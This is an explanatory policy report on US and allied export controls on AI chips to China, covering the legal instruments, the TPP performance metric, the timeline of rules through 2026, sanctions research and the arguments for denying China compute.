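# Do export controls on AI chips work? Compliance, effect on China's AI, cost and collateral damage

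## What the chip controls restrict and how they have changed

Export controls on AI chips forbid companies to sell the processors used for modern artificial intelligence, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and buyers without a government licence. The United States imposed the first broad set against China in October 2022 and has revised it every year since. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other leading makers of chipmaking equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. The controls work by limiting compute, the computing power available to Chinese developers for AI, whether they own the chips or rent them. People disagree about whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI and whether they have done more good than harm. Both questions are harder to answer because the rules have changed direction more than once.

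### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

Training and running an AI model both consist mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor is flexible but does comparatively few of these multiplications at a time. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, is much less flexible but has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work simultaneously. These units often handle numbers of only 16 or 8 bits, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and AI models still work well with the reduced precision. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of these chips, so performance also depends on how fast the links carry data.

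The arithmetic units also need a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. The H100's HBM delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which is still slow compared with the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one fragment of a word for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at full speed. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, so that they share each read, but memory speed still limits much of the work of running models.

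No country makes these chips alone. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of those sold on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The factories depend on a few equipment makers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own companies at most of these stages. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory, but all three trail the foreign leaders and have relied on foreign machines.

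American leverage therefore comes from chip design and chipmaking equipment, while most of the manufacturing happens in Asia. A law that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss most of the trade.

### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows BIS to change them without prior notice or public comment, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) points out. This partly explains why they have changed so often.

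Its basic instrument is a list of items, each described by its technical properties. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination must apply for a licence, and BIS judges the application under the review policy attached to that item. BIS refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve, while "case-by-case review" has no presumption either way. A change in review policy can open or close a market even if the list stays the same.

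The Entity List names companies and institutions to which sellers may not ship without a licence, even if the goods would not otherwise need one. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary, and in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. Within weeks, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that extension for a year.

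The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory contains American machines, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. Huawei was the first big case. When BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, American firms had to stop selling to it, but TSMC went on making the chips that Huawei designed. In 2020 BIS rewrote the rule to cover those chips, and Huawei lost its manufacturer. In 2022 BIS wrote a similar provision for AI chips in general.

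BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, and the public may learn of it only when the company tells its shareholders.

For years these tools all had the same gap because they applied to the movement of goods. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. Under that reading, a Chinese company could lawfully get remote access to chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not have imported them. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close the gap. The rule also asserts a position on whether some earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting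 GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those assertions "contestable".

### How the rules measure a chip

To say which chips are too powerful to sell, the rules need a number. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the main one has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

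The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by choosing another number format. TPP is based on the chip's "dense" speed. The rules don't count the doubled speed Nvidia also advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

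The October 2023 threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score and just below the 4,992 of Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020. Chips with lower scores can also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon. Otherwise a seller could split one forbidden chip into several permitted ones.

Analysts add up a country's compute using a related unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which counts each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to one H100. The figures below are calculated from the manufacturers' specifications and rounded.

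| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 1.32 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 8.0 |

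Both measures count only arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker substitute for the H100 that China could buy under the 2023 thresholds, and it counts as about a seventh of an H100e. But its memory is faster. In the 70-billion-parameter example, it reads the model in 17.5 milliseconds against the H100's 21, so it would produce text more quickly for a single user. The low score is a much better guide to training performance, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although its memory is over 40 percent faster than the H100's. Neither measure covers the links between chips, the quality of the software or how often the hardware fails. A total in H100e is best read as a count of arithmetic capacity, and comparisons between very different chips need some caution.

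US officials came to share this view. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The H200 policy of January 2026 caps TPP at 21,000 and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS gives as an example alongside the H200, is just under both limits.

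### The rules in order

| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei listing | Huawei goes on the Entity List; in 2020 the ban extends to chips that foreign factories make for it |
| October 2022 | First general rule on AI chips | Sellers to China need a licence for chips that exceed both a processing and a link-speed threshold, and for much advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Revision | The link-speed test goes, which catches chips that Nvidia had slowed to pass it; more countries need licences, as do Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere |
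| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rule | New controls on HBM and on more equipment, with new foreign direct product rules |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule" | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, with countries in tiers, and a control on the parameters of some advanced closed models |
| April 2025 | H20 ban | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
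| July 2025 | H20 reversal | The administration says that it will grant H20 licences |
| January 2026 | H200 policy | Applications for the H200 and similar chips move from presumed denial to case-by-case review, with conditions |
| May 2026 | Guidance | BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered firms outside China still need licences |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered firms, and for chip exports to five more countries |

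The changes were less orderly for the companies that had to comply than the table suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the most ambitious of these measures and had the least effect. Its main requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS told its enforcement officials to disregard them, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

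The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused confusion. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a branch elsewhere, such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one still applied. BIS took a year to confirm that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Counts of the chips that reached Chinese firms abroad during that year may therefore include shipments that sellers thought were legal.

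The H200 policy loosened the controls, as did a July rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. The November rule then restored some licence requirements and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It measures compute in total processing performance (TPP) and sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, for a data centre or a group of linked data centres.

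### What officials have said the controls are for

BIS presented the October 2022 rule as a military measure. Its announcement cited the use of advanced chips in Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later described the rule as a response to "national security concerns". The rule also covered civilian buyers, on the argument that China's government can pass whatever its companies obtain to its armed forces. But the controls had a broader aim from the beginning. Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That goal concerns China's whole technology sector and is much harder to meet, but some smuggling need not defeat it. A few thousand diverted chips could hardly change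 the balance between two national AI industries, even if they mattered a great deal to a weapons laboratory.

By the end of Biden's term, the broader aim had become more prominent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that part of its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), was meant to impair the capacity of certain countries and companies to make advanced chips. A month later, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to influence where in the world large AI data centres would be built.

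The Trump administration justified chip sales with nearly the same reason that earlier officials had given for refusing them. In January 2026 BIS said the H200 policy was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". The November announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states both that the world should adopt American technology and that adversaries should not exploit it. BIS added, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

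Officials' statements and the timing of their actions are evidence that the controls were also used for bargaining, a purpose none of these texts states. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the return of the H20 in July 2025 to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The suspension of the ownership rule in November 2025 was part of a truce between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump also asked for a 15 percent share of H20 revenue and then 25 percent for the H200. In November 2026, after the treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

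The controls still seem to serve purposes beyond bargaining. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Trump would probably have delayed it if he had wanted only a deal. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the two left unresolved.

Congress may soon limit how far the controls can be used in bargaining. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden (Shepardson and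 Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on the bill when the text was released.

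## How to judge whether a control works

Whether a chip control works depends on the aim it is judged against, because the controls have had several aims and the same control can serve one and fail another. The verdict also depends on which evidence one considers. Supporters often cite Chinese executives who complain that they can't get chips, while critics cite a smuggling case or an impressive Chinese model. All of these observations can be true at once because they come from different stages of one process.

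### From the rule to its result

A control meant to deny compute works in four steps: traders obey the rule, their compliance leaves Chinese developers with less compute, the shortage makes Chinese AI weaker, and weaker Chinese AI makes other countries more secure or AI development safer. Each step can fail even if the previous ones succeed.

Companies could obey the October 2022 rule, for example, without denying China much compute. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800, whose chip-to-chip links it had slowed to meet the rule's limit. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) puts Chinese orders for Nvidia chips in 2023 and 2024 at over $5 billion. The H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, so each H800 counted as one H100e.

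Less compute need not mean weaker models. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller assessed the controls' effects separately. He found that they had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and had kept Chinese companies from building AI data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. He also noted that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. Miller relied on public benchmark scores up to mid-2025, which are a fair guide to a model's quality but a poor guide to how many people its owner can serve.

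A weaker rival can also remain dangerous. Soviet technology trailed American technology from the 1970s on, as Lind and Mastanduno point out, yet the Soviet Union threatened NATO for decades.

A control may work even if some chips are smuggled. If smugglers supply a tenth of the chips Chinese companies wanted, the control may still have denied them the rest.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas warns that without agreed measures of success, analysts count whatever is easy to count. He treats compute as the main unit of the competition but doubts that national totals decide it. China could have far fewer chips than the United States and still gather enough in one place for one laboratory to match the leading American ones. A large national shortfall would then have little effect on the best Chinese model, at least until the largest training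 runs need millions of chips.

### Four tests, and how the answers change with time

A control that denies its target chips can still cost too much or hurt the wrong people. The four tests are therefore compliance, capability degradation (how much weaker the target's AI becomes), cost to the countries that impose the control, and collateral damage to third parties. Compliance has two meanings, so it has two rows below. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, measured in time.

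| Test | Measure | Data | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance by traders | Restricted chips that reach Chinese firms without a licence | Court cases, customs records, resale prices | Taking the cases that investigators discover for the whole trade |
| Compliance by the target state | Concessions that follow a demand | Official statements, changes in law and policy | Crediting the control with a concession that has another cause |
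| Capability degradation | Capability gap in months; number of users that developers can serve | Benchmark scores, release dates, limits on use | Attributing the whole gap to the control |
| Cost to the imposing side | Lost profit and research spending; cost of licensing and enforcement | Company accounts, agency budgets | Counting every lost Chinese sale, even if another customer bought the chip |
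| Collateral damage | Lost trade, higher prices and poorer access to chips in other countries | Trade statistics, company disclosures | Mixing the control's effects with those of tariffs and other disputes |

Durability matters for all four tests because a control's results can change over time. Smugglers find new routes and investigators close old ones. Chinese customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not come back to Nvidia, so a small loss of sales in the first year can become a large one by the fifth. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the rapid growth in demand for AI as one reason the controls are hard to enforce, and rejects the idea that American chips are a permanent chokepoint.

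How much a control's durability matters depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies or warfare. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* considers whether this will take two or three years, or a decade or more. A control that delays China by a year and then fails could still be very valuable if the change is only two or three years away. Over a decade or more, China may have time to build its own supply chain, and the same control might achieve little except to speed up that work.

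### What research on sanctions can tell us

Compliance with an export control can mean that traders follow the rule or that the target state changes its conduct to get the rule lifted. Either can happen without the other. Every exporter could obey a chip ban while Beijing changed nothing, or Beijing could make a concession to end a ban that smugglers had already made ineffective.

Most research on economic sanctions concerns the conduct of the target state. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) scored 204 observations from 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000. They graded the policy result from 1 (failure) to 4 (goals largely or entirely met) and the contribution of sanctions from 1 (negative) to 4 (decisive), then multiplied the two grades. A product of 9 or more counted as a success, so both grades had to be at least 3, meaning that the goals were at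 least partly met and sanctions helped substantially. If a government got everything it wanted but sanctions contributed little, the score was 4 × 2 = 8, a failure. Overall, 34 percent of the observations were successes. The rate was 31 percent where the aim was to impair the target's military potential, and most of those successes also involved covert or military action.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. He credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more credible reason for conceding. He accepted only 5 of the 40, which puts the success rate at about 4 percent of all 115 cases. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to force, including coups and assassinations, found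 no meaningful concession in 8, reclassified 6 as trade disputes and called 3 indeterminate.

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same case. In 1976 the United States threatened Taiwan with sanctions over its nuclear programme. Pape found no concession, because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Hufbauer and colleagues, writing ten years after his critique, gave the episode 16 out of 16 for success.

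Selection bias affects both counts. A government that would rather give in than suffer sanctions will usually give in when threatened, so the sanctions never take effect. Those that do take effect fall mostly on governments that have already decided to resist, so their success rate understates how well threats work. Hufbauer and colleagues reduced the problem by including threats, but they could include only those that left a record. Smuggling data are biased in a similar way, because they can include distributors taken to court for accepting suspicious orders but not those who turned such orders down.

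Pape's definitions matter more for the chip controls than his count does. He separates economic sanctions, which inflict pain to extract a concession, from a "strategic embargo", which withholds critical goods to prevent or delay military improvements. An embargo makes no demand, so the target has nothing to concede. The October 2022 rule was mainly an embargo, though Washington used a control as a sanction in 2025 when it allowed H20 sales in exchange for rare-earth magnets. Beijing's continued pursuit of AI is therefore no evidence that denial has failed, and neither the 34 percent nor the 4 percent is a sensible starting estimate of the odds that denial will work.

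### The Cold War precedent

The nearest precedent for denial is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on which technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. These included computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools.

Hufbauer and colleagues gave CoCom's controls a 3 for the policy result and a 2 for their contribution to it. Multiplied together, these give a 6, which counts as a failure, although allied cooperation received the highest grade. The controls look more successful when judged by how much they delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the electronics controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years over the Soviet Union. But he was judging his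 own programme, and "contributed to" leaves open how much of the lead would have existed anyway. The Defense Department later calculated from leaked Soviet documents that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

Much of the remaining lead probably had little to do with CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno, who report these estimates, argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted but could not absorb it. New methods put factory managers' quotas at risk. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers expand an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and make three turns counterclockwise. The CIA had reached a similar view by 1969, according to *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by the American diplomats' association,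 AFSA.

AFSA sees Moscow's hard lobbying against the controls as perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying is some evidence, as are the complaints of Chinese executives today, but governments and companies also protest against losses far too small to change a strategic balance.

CoCom also shows that the size of a leak can be a poor guide to the harm. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools worth $17 million, by AFSA's figure. The Soviet navy used them to make much quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Member governments also weakened the system by requesting exceptions, which numbered thousands a year by the 1970s.

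Several conditions make denial harder now than it was during the Cold War. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese companies have also proved very good at absorbing foreign technology. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* adds that many Cold War technologies were bulky and slow to change, whereas AI chips are small and easy to hide. The CoCom precedent applies better to chipmaking machines, which are still large and need regular service from their makers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes from CoCom that controls can delay a rival but not stop it. That seems right, but the Soviet figures are a poor guide to how long the delay would be in China.

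### What would have happened anyway

All of these judgements compare what happened with what would have happened without the controls (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and comparing the years before and after a rule instead can mislead. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and machines after the United States announced its controls and before its allies followed, so purchases were unusually high at first and would have fallen later even if the rules had stopped nothing.

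Miller argues in AI Frontiers that SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale. He thinks SMIC would then have bought many more with state support and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. China's actual output is a great success for the controls compared with that scenario, but looks like a failure compared with its output in 2019. Miller may overstate the loss, since SMIC would also have had to learn to run the machines reliably, which took richer rivals years. But any count starting in October 2022 would miss the effect of the blocked sale.

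Other causes complicate the comparison. China began subsidising its chip industry on a large scale well before 2022, and its main national chip fund dates from 2014. The controls made Beijing spend more, but some of the Chinese chips that critics attribute to the controls would exist without them. Beijing has also limited imports. In August 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Chips that Beijing keeps out should not be counted as denied by Washington, although Beijing might have been less wary of American chips if Washington had never cut them off.

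The third complication is the worldwide shortage of AI chips. Nvidia could not have filled every Chinese order even without the controls, because TSMC and the memory makers were already producing as much as they could. Because of the shortage, the controls denied China less compute and cost Nvidia fewer sales, since it could sell the same chips to other customers.

### The net shortfall

A simple equation brings these points together:

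net shortfall = compute denied − (smuggled + rented + made at home because of the ban)

Compute denied is what Chinese firms would have imported without the controls, minus what they still import lawfully. Here is one year with invented numbers, in H100e:

| Source of compute (invented figures) | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 150,000 |
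| Chips rented abroad | 0 | 200,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | 1,150,000 | 900,000 |

The controls deny China 700,000 H100e. Smuggling replaces 150,000, rental 200,000 and extra Chinese production 100,000, which leaves a shortfall of 250,000, or about 22 percent of what China would have had. Subtracting only smuggling would put the shortfall at 550,000. Subtracting smuggling, rental and all 250,000 Chinese-made chips, including those China would have made anyway, would put it at 100,000.

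The result is most sensitive to how much compute foreign suppliers would have delivered to China without the controls, which nobody can observe. Suppose the world shortage would have limited them to 800,000 H100e instead of a million. The compute denied then falls from 700,000 to 500,000, and the net shortfall falls from 250,000 to 50,000. Lowering the counterfactual by one fifth therefore reduces the effect by four fifths.

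The figure for chips made at home because of the ban can be negative, because a ban on chipmaking equipment holds back Chinese production even as a ban on chips encourages it. If Miller is right about SMIC, Chinese factories would have made more AI chips without the controls, and this lost output adds to the shortfall in the equation. Chinese firms would presumably also have imported fewer chips if they had made more at home, which offsets part of that increase.

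The shortfall also changes from year to year. If extra Chinese production in the example grew from 100,000 to 350,000 H100e and nothing else changed, the yearly shortfall would fall to zero. China would still lack the chips it had failed to get in earlier years, until those chips would have been too old to matter. If extra production grew further, China would gain more new compute each year under the controls than under open trade.

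## The case for denying China advanced chips

Before 2022 the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies, so the limit on what it sold them could rise as its own products improved. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned this "sliding scale" for advanced chips in favour of the largest possible lead. Under a sliding scale of two generations, Nvidia's H200 could be sold to China about now, because Blackwell has already followed its Hopper generation and Rubin was due to follow in late 2026. A limit fixed near the level of the A100, a chip from 2020, would block the sale however old the H200 became.

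Sullivan still supports the controls, and *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) describes relaxing them as "voluntarily surrendering" one of the most decisive advantages that America and its allies have. The view has support in both parties. On the right, supporters include John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and the Heritage Foundation, which published *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*. The most detailed arguments come from analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for Progress, and from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers and needs large amounts of the same scarce compute.

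### Compute as the input that America can withhold

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (CFR, December 2025) that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but not in hardware. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

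A shortage of compute limits the size of the models a developer can train, the number of customers it can serve and the amount of research it can do. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, by McGuire's figure. Research also needs compute because developers test new methods by running them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on research rather than on training and running its public models. Carnegie adds that the advantage of having more compute should compound, as more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more money for research.

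DeepSeek came close to the best American models in early 2025 at a much lower training cost, which is the obvious objection to denying China chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers it with an illustration in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. A method that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40 percent model to $5 million, but developers go on spending $10 million or more and get a better model. Once both countries know the method, a developer with ten times the compute is still 20 points ahead.

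The illustration assumes that each side has to do all the work behind its own progress. Chinese developers can avoid some of that work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) acknowledges that distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close, but says they need a certain amount of compute to do it well.

### Why a sale would add to China's total

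Withholding chips achieves little if China can make its own, but supporters of denial argue that China has no good substitute for the few American and allied suppliers at the hardest stages of production. SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, which has left it at the "7-nanometre" process that Nvidia last used for the A100. Memory is a separate obstacle. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory.

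Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) concludes that American chips sold to China would add to the country's supply rather than replace Huawei's chips. Chinese factories can't meet demand, so Huawei would still sell everything it made. Beijing would also keep requiring some buyers to use domestic chips, so American sales would do little to discourage Chinese chipmakers. Chinese supporters of imports seem to agree about the shortage. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, they argue that Chinese AI will fall well behind without the most advanced processors.

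Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales to China by saying that Nvidia was offering only its "fourth-best" chip. The Institute for Progress considers this the wrong comparison, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. It estimates that the H200 gives about 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. A Chinese company could therefore match an American supercomputer for about 50 percent more, and the state might pay part of the difference.

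That estimate assumes training with 8-bit numbers. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell handles much faster, the H200's performance per dollar falls to about a fifth of the B300's. The Institute also expected Hopper chips to remain useful for the most advanced training throughout 2026, and the H200 perhaps for longer. The case against selling the H200 gets weaker every year, although the same reasoning then applies to Blackwell.

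Even if the shortage is real, the claim that each sale adds a whole chip to China's total is too strong, because a company that can buy chips legally has less reason to smuggle or rent them. The Institute accepts this in its own scenarios, where China stops smuggling Blackwell chips once it can import a version of them. Some Chinese chips also stand idle. Chris Miller, in AI Frontiers, cites media reports that up to 80 percent may be unused, and suggests this is partly because state-owned companies run their data centres badly. The effect of a sale therefore depends on the buyer, and ByteDance or DeepSeek would surely use any extra H200s.

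### Scarce chips have other buyers

Supporters of denial also argue that it costs America little while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell them elsewhere. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips use much of the same memory, factory capacity and packaging. If suppliers can't expand, making H200s for China means making less for customers in America and allied countries.

Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead in computing power almost as much without a chip shortage as with one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gets 20 units of new compute in a year and China gets 1. If two units go to Chinese buyers instead of American ones, the totals become 18 and 3, and the American advantage falls from 20 times to 6. If factories can make two more units for China without taking any from America, the totals become 20 and 3, and the advantage falls to 6.7 times. The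 results are close because nearly all of the drop comes from tripling China's total. An end to the shortage would therefore make denial more expensive for Nvidia but would barely weaken the argument that denial protects the American lead.

### What a lead would be worth

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both it and America would have such systems, and he feared that China would direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. Denying China the chips would leave America and its allies as the only countries with these systems, at least for a while. That lead might last, because AI systems can help build better ones, and the country with more compute could run more of these automated researchers and pull further ahead.

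Anthropic's 2026 paper gives the goal a size and a date: a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models by 2028. It says such a lead would help democracies to set the rules for AI, and would leave more time for safety work. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much more compute this would take. If the compute used for the largest models keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, then

delay in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(4.2)

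By this formula, a country whose rival has 4.2 times as much compute would be a year behind, and one whose rival has about 18 times as much would be two years behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls, which corresponds to a lead of 20 months. The goal is consistent with that estimate, but the formula leaves out distillation, differences in skill and the possibility that China concentrates its chips in one laboratory. The 20-month figure is best treated as an upper estimate of the lead that compute alone could produce, unless AI does begin to accelerate its own development.

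How much the lead matters depends on how AI develops. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" if AI could reach superintelligence, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing for the most advanced systems. They see less benefit in other cases, such as if AI levels off for a long period.

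Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) uses the same framework to defend the H200 sales, arguing that AI progress had "plateaued". That claim was soon out of date. In April, two months after the article, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Another argument for strict controls doesn't depend on superintelligence. Michael Horowitz, one of three experts in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, argues that military competition could peak well before commercial competition. Many American commanders believe that Xi wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027, and Horowitz cites research showing that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia chips.

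Amodei's best-known remark on the subject is less helpful. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he compared the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A single warhead is dangerous, but his argument is about millions of chips and gives little reason to oppose selling a few thousand.

### Why leaks do not make denial pointless

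Most supporters of the controls could agree with the common objection that China gets restricted chips anyway, and with Chatham House's view that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, for example, defends the controls while saying that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

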